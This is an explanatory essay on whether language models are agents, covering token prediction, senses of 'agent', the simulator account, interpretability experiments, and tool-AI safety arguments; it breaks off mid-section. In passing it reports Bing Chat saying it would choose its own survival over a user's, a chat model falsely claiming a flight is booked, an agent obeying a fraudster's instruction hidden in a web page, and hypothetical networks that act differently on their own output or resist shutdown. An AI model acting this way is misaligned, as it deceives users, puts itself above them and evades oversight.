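# Can a language model be an agent? The arguments against, and how they were revised

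## What was claimed, and what "agent" means

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every piece of text that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built around such networks. From 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, until early 2023, many researchers, philosophers and writers on AI safety held that language models were not agents. They argued that the models had no goals and did nothing in the world, and some people concluded that the models were therefore safer than the AI systems earlier writers had worried about. A few years later, the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were selling "agents" that write software or operate a web browser, each with a language model inside.

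It is hard to say whether the later products refute the earlier claim, because people used "language models are not agents" to make at least four different claims and applied them to different things. The meaning of "agent" also ranges from a weak sense that includes thermostats to a strong one that may exclude every machine yet built.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, follow GPT-3 through the phrase "Elephants don't play". Software cuts the phrase into five tokens (Ele, phants, don, 't, play) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. The numbers then pass through 96 successive blocks of arithmetic. What the arithmetic does depends on the network's weights, 175 billion adjustable values in GPT-3's case, and the result is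 a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. A program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose that at T = 1 "chess" has a probability of 60%, a full stop 25% and "video" 15%. Lowering T to 0.5 raises "chess" to about 81%, and as T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%. The program adds the chosen token to the end of the text and repeats the whole calculation, well over a thousand times for a thousand-word reply, until it draws a token that marks the end or the text reaches its maximum length.

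Training sets the network's weights. They start out random, so the first predictions are nonsense. For each passage of real text, the training program computes an error, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A network with only this training is a base model. Companies then post-train it using example conversations, human ratings and, more recently, success at tasks. Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that post-training changes the same weights that hold the network's knowledge, rather than adding a removable filter to a neutral core. An argument about base models therefore may not apply to the products people use.

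The prompt is the text that the network receives. In a chat product it contains the company's instructions, the conversation so far and the user's latest message. All of it must fit in a context window, which was 2,048 tokens for GPT-3 and around 200,000 for Anthropic's Claude models in mid-2025. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, and the network keeps nothing from one call to the next. A chat feels continuous because the program resends the earlier conversation with each message. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest testing this by asking the model to think of a number and keep it secret. The model has no number in mind unless one is written somewhere in the text, hidden or visible. Products that "remember" a user store notes outside the network and paste them into later prompts.

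If agency needs memory, this seems to be strong evidence against the network being an agent. But Barandiaran and Almendros also compare the network with Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and guides himself with notes and photographs. Shelby does pursue a goal, but the comparison leaves open whether to attribute this to him alone or to him together with his notes. Much of the later dispute about language models concerns a similar question.

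### Three senses of "agent"

Software developers use "agent" in an undemanding sense. Simon Willison, a programmer who had avoided the term for years and once collected 211 definitions of it on Twitter, settled on one in September 2025. In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, he wrote that a language-model agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (Willison, 2025). A tool is anything that the surrounding program, called the scaffold, can do on request, such as searching the web or running code. The scaffold supplies the prompt, carries out the action specified in the model's output, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The earlier steps stay in the prompt and serve as short-term memory. ReAct and AutoGPT were early examples of this agent loop. "To achieve a goal" adds little more than a stopping condition, and Willison deliberately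 leaves open who sets the goal, since one model can assign a task to another.

In this engineering sense, whether a system is an agent depends on how its components are connected, so it can be an agent even if it fails at everything it attempts.

In the behavioural sense, something is an agent to the degree that it can reach an outcome in different ways and switches to another when one is blocked. A traveller whose train is cancelled does this by looking for a bus. A thermostat does not, because it keeps closing a circuit when the room is cold even after someone has unplugged the heater. It does count as an agent under the looser textbook definition by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, which Willison also collected. They define an agent as something that acts in an environment, and their examples range from worms to countries. Establishing that a system is an agent in the behavioural sense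 means putting obstacles in front of it and watching what it does.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, propose a somewhat higher threshold. An agent's history, the actions available to it and its environment must all shape what it does and which goals it forms, and its actions and goals must change all three in turn. The two authors judged that the language models of 2024 fell short, but thought a system might meet the threshold by combining two existing designs, one that gave simulated characters a memory and one that planned chemistry experiments.

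Philosophers often also require that the goals, norms or interests be the agent's own. Barandiaran and Almendros set three conditions. The system must produce and maintain itself as something distinct from its surroundings (individuality). Its way of maintaining itself must determine what counts as good or bad for it (normativity). And it must be the source of its interactions with its environment, rather than merely react to it (interactional asymmetry). A bacterium swimming toward sugar meets all three conditions. It builds its own membrane, sugar is good for it because it would otherwise fall apart, and it propels itself. A language model fails on individuality and normativity, since people build it, keep it running and choose the function that its training minimises. It partly meets interactional asymmetry, because an agent loop lets the model's output shape what it receives next.

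This is a respectable account of what living things have and software lacks, but it tells us almost nothing about what a system can accomplish or damage. A bacterium meets the standard and a working travel-booking program fails it, because the standard concerns where goals come from. Not all philosophers accept it, either. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves note that theories which explain the mind as information processing can easily count language models as agents, and that Luciano Floridi has described them as agency without intelligence. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), whether "agent" is a misnomer for systems without intrinsic goals depends largely on how demanding a notion of agency one starts from. An early survey of the field, *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023), separates the two uses of the word. It accepts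 that AI systems have agency if that means a capacity to act, but holds that an "AI agent" is still not an agent in the philosophical sense.

The two positions are compatible, and Willison holds both. He calls a model that uses tools in a loop an agent, and in the same post he denies that such a system can form its own goals and intentions or be held accountable for its decisions.

### Agents, genies, oracles and tools

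Many of those who denied that language models were agents had an older list in mind. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorted possible advanced AIs into types he called castes. Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators*, a blog essay on language models, illustrates most of them with global warming. An agent, which Bostrom called a "sovereign", has the built-in goal of stopping global warming and works toward it without further instructions. A genie carries out an order, such as writing and sending an angry letter to the coal industry, and waits for the next one. An oracle only answers questions, such as how best to stop global warming. Bostrom's list also included tools, which are not goal-directed and resemble ordinary software. Tool AI, meaning an AI that supplies answers or plans for people to act on, had been a safety proposal since 2012.

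*Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, places the castes on two scales. One is oversight, or how much say people keep in what the AI does. The other is goal-directedness, or how far the AI acts on a set of preferences rather than merely reacting to stimuli or following rules regardless of consequences. The castes don't fit neatly on either scale. The line between genie and sovereign is fine, and an oracle could be a plain tool or a goal-directed system that its builders allow only to answer questions. Bostrom also thought that each caste could more or less emulate the others. If he was right, showing that an AI is currently an oracle does little to establish what someone could build from it later.

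GPT-3 fitted none of the castes well. Astral Codex Ten describes it mishandling a plain order to write a poem about trees, which a genie would have carried out. It also describes a user who got a foolish answer to a question, then got a good one by asking how a very intelligent AI would answer it. An oracle would have given the good answer the first time. In September 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus had proposed that such a network was a simulator, which continues texts according to learned rules and has no stake in the characters who appear in them.

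### Four claims in one sentence

The simulator account distinguishes the network, meaning the trained weights, from the character, meaning the persona in the text the network produces, such as a helpful assistant or Darth Vader. The word "model" is used for both. Astral Codex Ten argues that when GPT-3 writes that it likes the user, this is the sort of thing the character would say and isn't evidence of how the network regards anybody. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) likewise allows that a character can appear to have beliefs and goals that it would be wrong to ascribe to the system that generates it.

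The system is the network together with its scaffold. What it can do may differ a great deal from what the network can do alone. Lin cites a program that looked up current information and put it in GPT-4's prompt, which improved the model's accuracy on FreshQA, a test of factual questions, by between 32.6% and 49.0% without changing its weights.

With the network, the character and the system kept apart, the sentence "language models are not agents" breaks up into these claims:

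1. The network has no goals. It predicts text, and whatever goals there are belong to the characters.
2. The network cannot act, because it puts out nothing except probabilities for tokens.
3. No system built on such a network can act competently. It will lose the thread, or make mistakes faster than it corrects them.
4. Language models are therefore safe, or at any rate safer than agents.

These claims need different evidence. Whether the network has goals depends on its training and what happens inside its weights. The claim that it cannot act is nearly true by definition, so it matters little. A chess program cannot lift a bishop either, but it can still win if somebody moves the pieces for it. Competence has to be measured, and any result applies only to the models of its time. The claim about safety is an inference that needs a further premise, that the danger comes only from goals in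 the network or only from things that can act unaided. Astral Codex Ten recognized the need for such a premise. It called GPT "genuinely" not an agent and expected the same of GPT-4 and GPT-5, but one answer it offered was that a pure simulator is nothing to worry about, while a simulator trained to play one character might be, since the character could have dangerous goals.

### A request to book a flight

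Suppose someone types, "Book me the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday." A base model continues the text, probably with more of the customer's message, perhaps a preference for a window seat. A chat model without tools replies as a helpful assistant. It may list some airlines, or it may write "Your flight is booked" even though it hasn't booked one.

Suppose the same chat model is put in a scaffold that can search for fares and make payments. The model writes a search request, and the scaffold runs the search and adds the fares to the prompt. The model then writes a request to buy the cheapest fare. That seat has just sold out, so the scaffold adds the error message to the prompt, and at the next call the model writes a request to buy the next cheapest fare. This purchase goes through, and the airline has a booking within a minute.

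Whether this shows that language models are agents depends on the sense of "agent". The system is an agent in the engineering sense, and it showed a little of the flexibility that the behavioural sense requires. Someone can accept this and still deny that the network has goals, because if the user changes one word of the prompt, the same weights will produce requests for flights to Oslo, or a short story about a man who misses his plane. The assistant character did have a goal, for as long as the text maintained it. Barandiaran and Almendros could accept all of this and still deny that anything in the arrangement was an agent, because nothing in it stood to gain or lose by the trip.

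One successful booking does not establish competence either. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, a system that uses a web browser, with a similar demonstration of making a restaurant reservation. Willison reported that it often stopped to ask for confirmation, and that OpenAI's staff took over to enter the credit card details. In October of that year the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that agents "just don't work". By an agent he meant something one could employ like an intern, which would learn on the job and remember what it was told. Willison replied that there were already coding agents that were very good at running tools in a loop. The two disagreed less than their wording suggests, since Karpathy was talking about competence at a whole job and Willison about competence at a kind of task.

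The booking system could be unsafe even if the network doesn't want anything. It could buy a ticket for the wrong Friday, or follow an instruction that a fraudster had hidden in a web page. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* makes the same point about characters, arguing that once a model playing a character can send an email, the difference between acting and pretending to act starts to look "a little moot". Someone could also accept that the system is an agent and think it safe enough, if it has a spending limit and must ask before it pays.

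Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed tool AI in May 2012. Bostrom's book followed in July 2014 and GPT-3 in mid-2020. janus's essay came out in September 2022, ReAct in October and ChatGPT in November. AutoGPT and BabyAGI appeared in the spring of 2023, in a wave of such projects that Barandiaran and Almendros date from March to June. Anthropic demonstrated a model operating a computer in October 2024, and OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 and ChatGPT agent in July. By March 2026 Willison was using "agentic engineering" to mean writing software with coding agents.

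## The argument that a text predictor has no goals

The claim that the network has no goals rests on an argument that several writers made between 2020 and 2023, each in slightly different terms. Put as a list, it runs:

1. Training shapes the network for one task only, which is predicting the next token of existing text.
2. The network does nothing to make its predictions come true.
3. With the right prompts, it will play characters with opposite goals equally well.
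4. Therefore it has no goal of its own.
5. An agent must have a goal, so the network is not an agent.

Premise 1 does not establish the conclusion by itself. Evolution selects animals for leaving descendants, yet animals want food and warmth, so a process that selects for one thing can produce something that pursues another. Premises 2 and 3 therefore have to rule out the likely goals. If the network wanted its predictions to be accurate, it would presumably interfere with the text it had to predict. If it wanted what one of its characters wants, it would play that character's opponents badly. Even if it does neither, it could have some other kind of goal, so step 4 is an inference from missing evidence, not a proof.

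### What the prediction loss rewards

The prediction loss is the average, over a text, of the error that training on text reduces. For N tokens x_1, …, x_N, it is

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ_t log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here θ stands for the network's weights and p_θ for the probabilities they produce. A network that gave every token in the text a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

A network achieves a low loss by matching the frequencies in the text. Suppose a passage continues with "yes" in 70% of cases and "no" in 30%. A network that gives "yes" a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61, using natural logarithms. One that gives "yes" 50% has an average loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 99% has an average loss of 1.39, because its loss is large whenever the passage continues with "no". The loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so if most people online answer a question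 wrongly, the network lowers its loss by predicting the wrong answer.

The loss also doesn't measure how predictions affect the text, because during this training they don't affect it. If the network assigns "yes" a probability of 99% and the stored text has "no", the training program records the error and moves on to the next position with "no" in place. A network that tried to steer the text therefore wouldn't lower its loss by doing so.

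janus, whose essay *Simulators* made this point in 2022, contrasted it with another way of training, in which one network generates whole images and a second network judges whether they look real. One image generator of this kind, which drew anime characters, always put them in poses that hid their hands. Hands are hard to draw convincingly, and the generator controlled which images the judge saw, so training favoured avoiding them. A network that learns from the prediction loss has no such escape, since it must predict every hand in the data.

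janus added a qualification in a footnote. The loss sums over all positions in a text, and the calculation at later positions reuses intermediate results from earlier ones. Training therefore also favours working things out early if they will help later. So the network may prepare for what is coming, although it cannot change what is coming.

### From the chameleon to the role-player

David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind at New York University, gave an early version of the argument in July 2020, in Zimmermann's collection *Philosophers On GPT-3*. He wrote that GPT-3 "does not look much like an agent", because it didn't seem to have goals or preferences beyond completing text. He compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents. He also compared it to an engine that could drive many agents, and suggested that perhaps people should assess the systems it drives for signs of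 agency. Coupling a language model to other mechanisms, he thought, might make up for its lack of perception and action.

In the same collection, Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, gave a small demonstration of premise 3. GPT-3 called itself Sarah and praised science when the prompt began with a Sarah who likes science, but called itself Bob and criticized science when the prompt began with a Bob who thinks science is nonsense. Askell's explanation was that many different people had written the training text, so the network had no single identity or set of beliefs across prompts.

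*Simulators* turned these remarks into a theory. janus compared the network to the laws of physics, which govern both a falling rock and a student taking an exam. A wrong answer on the exam shows a gap in the student's knowledge, not a flaw in the laws of physics. In this theory, the network is a simulator, like the laws of physics, and the characters and other processes in the text are simulacra, like the student. The question "Is GPT an agent?" then has to be answered separately for the simulator and for each simulacrum.

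Janus used this to derive the "prediction orthogonality thesis", which holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objective, and with any degree of skill up to a limit set by the model's own power. The derivation assumes that an agent's intelligence and goals can vary independently, which is the older orthogonality thesis, and that agents are in principle predictable. A lower loss therefore need not make the network, or the characters it simulates, any better at pursuing goals, because a better predictor also predicts incompetent agents more accurately.

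Some people said that the network is itself an agent, but one that cares only about playing roles. janus replied that such an agent should also try to make its text easier to predict, improve itself as a predictor, and stop anyone from shutting it down. Prediction training gives no reason to expect these behaviors, and janus had seen no sign of them, so there was no need to suppose that such an agent existed. But this reply relies partly on janus not having seen the behaviors in GPT-3, which had few opportunities to show them.

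In January 2023, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, flatly denied that GPT was an agent. He gave the example of a person whose job is to predict the text of a manuscript, and who might phone a librarian at Oxford to ask what it says. GPT doesn't consider options like this, he wrote, even though ChatGPT could probably explain how to call a librarian. He expected that later models wouldn't consider them either.

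The network in the example can only output probabilities, so its failure to use a telephone is weak evidence about its goals. A later model with a search tool may well write a request to look the manuscript up if a user asks what it contains. That request helps answer the user's question, which is in the prompt, but does nothing to reduce the prediction loss, which no program is computing by then. Alexander's forecast therefore holds up as a claim about whether prediction is a goal of the network, but not as a claim that better models would keep ignoring ways of finding things out.

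Murray Shanahan of DeepMind and Imperial College London, with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, presented the idea in an academic paper in May 2023. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* distinguishes three levels. The simulator has no agency, "not even in a degraded sense". The chatbot that people talk to acts, but not for itself. A character can play the part of someone who acts for himself. The paper compares the chatbot to an improvising performer who settles on a role only as the scene develops.

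They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, which works like the test with a secret number. When the guesser gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its earlier answers. If the guesser regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits equally well, which could not happen if it had chosen one at the start. The three authors think the same is true of roles. At any moment many characters are consistent with the text so far, and each new token rules some of them out.

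This is good evidence that the network had not fixed on an object, but it does not by itself show that goals are unsettled too. A chess player might toss a coin to choose between two openings and still want to win with either. To show that a goal is unsettled, one would have to regenerate the text many times and find the character pursuing different goals. That is likely early in a conversation, but after twenty pages about a detective hunting a thief, the detective will still be hunting the thief in nearly every continuation.

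### A story with two opponents

The example of the detective and the thief tests premise 3. The network has to predict the thief's next trick and, a paragraph later, the detective's response. If the network shared the thief's aim, its predictions of the detective should be worse. The prediction loss would not favour that, since it counts both characters' tokens alike.

A simple piece of probability explains why one network can serve both. Suppose that a range of possible authors a could have written a text. An ideal predictor's probability for the next token is then

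p(x_t | context) = Σ_a p(a | context) · p(x_t | a, context)

A text predictor combines the next words that different possible authors would be likely to write, weighting each author by how probable it is, given the text so far, that this author wrote it. A prompt changes these weights. No author's aims have special status in the calculation, and neither do the aims of characters within a story.

Playing opposed characters shows that the network lacks the aims of either one, but it could still have an aim as their author. A novelist who writes both sides of a quarrel may want very much to finish the book. janus allowed for an implied author whose intentions differ from those of the characters, though the prompt can replace the author as easily as the character. If the first page is changed from a comedy to a tragedy, the same network will write a story in which the detective fails.

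The "equally well" part of the claim is harder to defend. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) reports results from TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen so that the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, a model answered about 38% of the questions truthfully. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt said that a Professor Smith had given the answers after careful thought, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Neither of these last two prompts gave any information about the test questions. With the ordinary prompt, larger models were wrong more often than small ones, as one would expect if training rewards matching the internet and larger models match it better.

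The model thus imitated both a careful professor and a crank with the same weights, and it imitated the crank better, since even Professor Smith got 42% of the questions wrong. Common misconceptions and gaps in knowledge explain this difference as well as a slight preference for falsehood would. Premise 3 requires only the weaker claim that no aim persists across characters after allowing for the frequencies in the training text.

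That standard also applies to alarming examples. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat reportedly told a user that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would probably choose its own. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* points out that the training text contains many people who want to survive and many fictional AIs that turn on humans to protect themselves, so the network should be able to produce such a character easily. The explanation is plausible, but almost any single remark would fit some character, so only a comparison across many prompts could distinguish a role from a settled preference.

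### A prompt that describes a planner

Suppose the prompt describes an engineer who must get medicine to a village by Friday and has just learned that the bridge is down. To predict what she writes next, a network has to give higher probability to steps that would get the medicine there than to steps that wouldn't. If it does this well for situations that no training text describes, it must be computing something about which steps would get the medicine to the village. It is then true both that the network only predicts text and that it works out how to reach a goal.

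janus conceded as much. *Simulators* says that GPT can act like an agent, and asks whether actions aren't what matters in the end. It credits the characters with planning, testing hypotheses and persuading people, and calls GPT the only existing way to create AI agents that behave capably outside toy settings. What janus denied was that the network has the characters' goals.

Andreas argued that language models, when predicting text, sometimes form rough, partial internal representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced it. He also argued that these representations influence what the model writes, much as a person's intentions influence what the person says.

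His clearest demonstration is a toy encyclopedia. It has three kinds of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, contradictions included. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements, each by a single author, and trained a small network on them without saying who had written what. He then did three things:

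- He sampled new articles. Of these, 31% were consistent with an A-type author and 33% with a B-type author, while the other 36% fitted only an O-type author.
- He tried to read the author's type from the network's internal state after five tokens of an article. A simple linear model got it right 98% of the time on articles it had not seen.
- He set the network's starting state to the average state for A-type articles. The network then produced A-type statements 89% of the time.

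The network had learned to tell the authors apart because this helps with prediction, and anyone who set the internal variable could choose which author it imitated. Andreas asked whether the network as a whole was an agent with something to communicate and answered "Clearly not", because its view of its little world wasn't consistent from one sample to the next.

Networks trained on real text gave similar results. Alec Radford and colleagues trained one on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether a review was favourable. This unit predicted the ratings of film reviews with 92% accuracy. When it was held at its highest value the network wrote praise, and at its lowest, complaints. Belinda Li and colleagues edited a network's representation of a beaker from full to empty. The network then never wrote an instruction to pour the beaker out.

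These experiments show less about goals than about beliefs and attitudes. The beaker experiment concerns a belief, and a reviewer's wish to praise a pair of trousers is about the simplest kind of intention. For goals, Andreas relied on the TruthfulQA prompts, which changed the model's behaviour but did not show what changed inside it. He called the findings "narrow slices" useful for specific tasks. They still rule out one reading of step 4, on which nothing inside the network corresponds to anybody's aims. The network can represent an aim that guides its output, and represent a different one when the prompt changes.

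Training a network to predict can even produce a system that pursues a score. *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents*, a forum post, describes a network that learns to predict records of a task as if they were text. Each record lists the states of the world, the actions and the rewards. To use the network, someone starts a new record with a high reward already written in, has the network predict the action that would go with it, and carries out that action. Premise 1 is true of this network, since it has learned only to predict. The goal is the reward written at the start of the record, and if that reward is low, the same network should predict the moves of a poor player.

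### When the output becomes the input

Premise 2 seems plausible because, during training, the network's predictions don't affect the text it has to predict. But when the network generates text, the program samples a token from each prediction and adds it to the context, so each prediction helps determine what the network must predict next.

One draw can greatly change the text that follows. Andreas considers a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are". Suppose, using invented numbers, that one author in a thousand believes rutabagas are sentient, that half of these believers would write "sentient" next, and that only one in 100,000 of the other authors would. If the program happens to draw "sentient", the probability that a believer is writing jumps from 0.1% to about 98%. The network will now predict further evidence for the sentience of rutabagas, page after page if the program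 keeps running. No one chose this aim, and it resides more in the text than in the weights, since deleting the word would remove it.

The engineer with the medicine is a more useful example of the same thing. Each sensible step in the text makes it more likely that a competent planner is writing, which makes another sensible step more likely. A goal can therefore persist across many calls to a network that stores nothing between them.

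None of this shows that the network steers the text to make its predictions easier. Ryan Greenblatt's *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* (2023) showed instead that the prediction loss does little to constrain generated text. A language model could be given one extra token that never occurs in the training data. The altered model gives this token a probability of 1% at every step until it appears, scaling its other predictions down to match, and then repeats it forever. On real text, the change raises the loss by only about 0.01 per token in the units used above. But the chance that a generated text of 1,000 tokens contains the token is 1 − 0.99^1000, or 99.996%. After the token first appears, the model could output anything without further increasing its loss.

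Greenblatt's second example avoids even the small increase in loss. Suppose every text in the data starts with 30 tokens that are a cryptographic hash of the next 30, a scrambled summary that is easy to check but practically impossible to work backwards from. A network could check whether the two halves match, which they always would in real text and almost never would in text it had generated itself. It could therefore tell its own output from real data and behave entirely differently on its own output, with the same very low loss.

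The examples count against the argument whether or not GPT-3 did this. They show that premise 1, even together with a very low loss, doesn't determine how a network behaves once it reads its own output. (A perfect predictor would be an exception, but no real network is one.) Greenblatt observed that in practice models often fall into repetitive loops that real text almost never contains, though he wasn't sure he was interpreting this correctly.

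The loops look a little like the behaviour janus said an agent that valued prediction would show, since repeated text is very easy to predict. The simpler explanation is that three repetitions in a row make a fourth likely. One could test which is right by making repetition lead to text that is harder to predict and seeing whether the loops stop.

### Would it act differently if its actions had other effects?

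In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton, Ramana Kumar and four colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, turned that kind of experiment into a definition. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its way of acting if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent under this definition, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit does qualify, since it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

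Their worked example is a mouse on a row of three icy squares. It starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right. It reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left does so with probability 0.30. If the cheese is instead on the right with probability only 0.1, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this goes left. A further check tests whether the mouse is responding for the sake of the result. If its choice no longer affects where it ends up, moving the cheese should no longer affect its choice.

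Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which is training on rewards. Once training has ended and the weights are fixed, the system generally will not adapt to a changed environment, but the training process would have produced a different system in a different environment.

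Applying the test to a base model separates things that were conflated in the original argument. The first is the training process. If the loss had rewarded different predictions, training would have produced a different network, so the process counts as an agent whose objective is a low loss. It doesn't count as one that tries to influence the text, because no prediction could affect the text. This explains why premise 2 holds.

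The finished network has fixed weights, like the thermostat, and by itself would seem to fail the test. But Kenton and colleagues note that it is easy to tell a person, for instance in ordinary language, that his actions will have different effects, and a language model can be told in the same way. Suppose the prompt describes a prisoner, a red lever that opens the door and a blue one that floods the cell. A capable model will have the prisoner pull the red lever. If we swap the two descriptions, he pulls the blue one. If we write instead that neither lever is connected to anything, he should have no reason to prefer either. The prisoner passes the test for as long as he is in the prompt, even though the weights have not changed.

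He passes only if the change appears in the text. If someone rewired a real lever and the change wasn't in the prompt, the model would go on writing "red". Whether a language model adapts to the real effects of its output therefore depends on whether it receives information about them, which the prediction argument doesn't cover.

### Is "simulator" the right word?

In 2024 *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claimed that nobody had disagreed with *Simulators* in nearly two years. A commenter offered four people as counterexamples, Greenblatt, Beth Barnes, Oliver Habryka and Alex Turner. Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, the forum where *Simulators* appeared, had called the essay's core thesis wrong. Turner had praised the essay for showing how wrong earlier speculation had been, but thought that talk of "simulating stuff" often gave a false sense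 of understanding.

Habryka objected that a simulation works out the future by applying rules of change step by step, and that GPT-4 probably doesn't do this for much of its text. Suppose a text gives a hash followed by the message that produced it. The writer had the message first and computed the hash from it, so simulating the writer gives the network no way to get from the hash to the message. Habryka thought the network mostly just solves the problem when it is given arithmetic or a hard geography question. In his view, the important feature of the training was its short-sightedness, with a score for each token, and the word "simulator" added little to that.

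Defenders of the essay answered that Greenblatt had misread it. On their interpretation, the network simulates the text by supplying the rule that takes it from one token to the next, and need not contain a model of the writer's brain or of the Earth. Greenblatt thought it fine to treat the text in this way but saw little interesting structure in it. He accepted a different reading as the correct one, on which the network simulates a spread of possible worlds that narrows as the prompt supplies more information, but said that this isn't what people usually mean by "simulation". He gave the example of a text that opens with the politician John McCain tending bar at a seedy nightclub. He estimated that one of OpenAI's models would assign about a 90% probability to the text coming from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, but would presumably spread its probability over many possible writers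 rather than single one out. He preferred to call this a prediction. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, basically agreed and said that he and his co-authors had chosen "predictor" over "simulator" for much the same reasons.

Most of this dispute is about a word, but Habryka's objection matters for the argument about goals. On the simulator account, only the characters pursue goals. But if the network applies the same general problem-solving methods whichever character is speaking, then some of what makes the characters effective belongs to the network. Having such methods is still not the same as having a goal, since a chess program's search routine will look for the best move for White or for Black, or for the worst move if someone reverses the sign of the score. Step 4 therefore holds if it means that a base model has shown no aim that stays the same from prompt to prompt, but not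 if it means that the network has no part in pursuing aims.

The argument also survives only for base models. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* covers only these, and warns that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down once reinforcement learning has altered the weights. Alexander had once thought that training on human ratings had stopped ChatGPT from being a simulator, but by January 2023 he thought that it was still simulating and had merely learned to play one character, a helpful assistant, all the time. But if the same character appears whatever the prompt, premise 3 is no longer true as it stands, because the model no longer takes on opposite goals equally easily.

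## The argument that a model which is not an agent is safe

Suppose that a base model really has no goals. Many people have thought that this settles a question about safety, because the best-known arguments for an AI catastrophe concern a system that wants something and finds people in its way. Their reasoning runs:

1. The danger from advanced AI comes from systems that pursue goals.
2. A language model doesn't pursue goals. It only answers.
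3. People decide what to do with the answers.
4. Therefore the danger is absent, or much smaller.

Even if the argument's premises are all true, they don't show that the danger is absent. A system without goals has no motive to lie to its owner or resist being switched off, but a chemist can still misuse a correct answer, and a patient can still act on a wrong one. The claim worth arguing about is that the danger is much smaller. That depends on how much of the danger comes from the system's motives, and on whether people will go on deciding what to do with the answers.

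### Google Maps as a model for advanced AI

The argument is older than GPT-3. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend donations to the institute, a charity that expected advanced AI to maximise a utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes. The institute hoped to find a formula that would be good for humanity. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster on switching on such a system at over 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument that its formula was safe. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

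He suggested building something more like Google Maps. It considers many routes, scores each on factors such as distance and traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route changes the settings and gets another, and the program has nothing to gain by tricking anybody. Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two programs with the same first step:

- **Tool:** calculate which action A would maximise a parameter P, given the data D. Then show the user A, its likely effects and some good alternatives.
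- **Agent:** calculate which action A would maximise P, given D. Then carry out A.

For the flight to Lisbon, D would be Friday's fares, P would be cheapness, and A would be buying a particular seat. Unlike the tool, which only displays the fare, the agent pays it.

If programmers can separate a program's calculation from the action that follows, they can always have it display the result instead of acting on it. Karnofsky believed this separation was possible for practically all existing software, so he expected the first very capable AIs to be tools too. He also suspected, though he was not highly confident, that intelligence works by listing possible actions and scoring them before taking any. A tool might misread a question and rank a bad option first, but there would be no reason to expect it to deceive its users deliberately. He distinguished such a tool from the boxed oracle that the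 institute sometimes discussed, which has goals and would want to get out.

Karnofsky had already heard several objections. Some people told him that an AI which rewrites its own code would inevitably become an agent. He answered that the rewriting could stop after a set number of rounds and leave a better tool. Others said that a tool would have to act in order to collect data. He answered that the tool could treat its data as fixed and report that more data would help. Others said that somebody would build an agent anyway, to get ahead of rivals. He didn't deny this, but he thought such a person would be ignoring conventional wisdom out of "shortsighted greed", and that the remedy was security against people who launch unsafe agents.

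GPT-3 resembles Karnofsky's tool in that it has no step that carries out an action, but it is otherwise a poor match. Karnofsky's tool lets the user see the options, their scores and the parameter behind the scores, and he counted this transparency among its main advantages. A language model scores tokens, so it can recommend a flight without containing a list of scored flights, and no programmer specified what makes one recommendation better than another. People who called language models safe because they were tools were therefore relying on an argument made for a more transparent kind of program.

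The claim about existing software was also overstated. A car's stability control brakes a wheel and an operating system moves data in memory without asking for approval. Engineers tend to have software offer suggestions where people want to decide and have time to, and to automate the rest.

### GPT-3 as evidence

In September 2021 Richard Ngo of OpenAI debated the question with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute that Karnofsky criticised, in two long sessions on a chat server. Ngo thought it plausible that people would build AIs that understood the world much better than humans do but were much less agentic, by which he roughly meant that they would lack large-scale motives and the ability to pursue them for long. He argued that evolution shaped humans to survive and compete for power, and that nobody trains a network that way to answer questions about physics.

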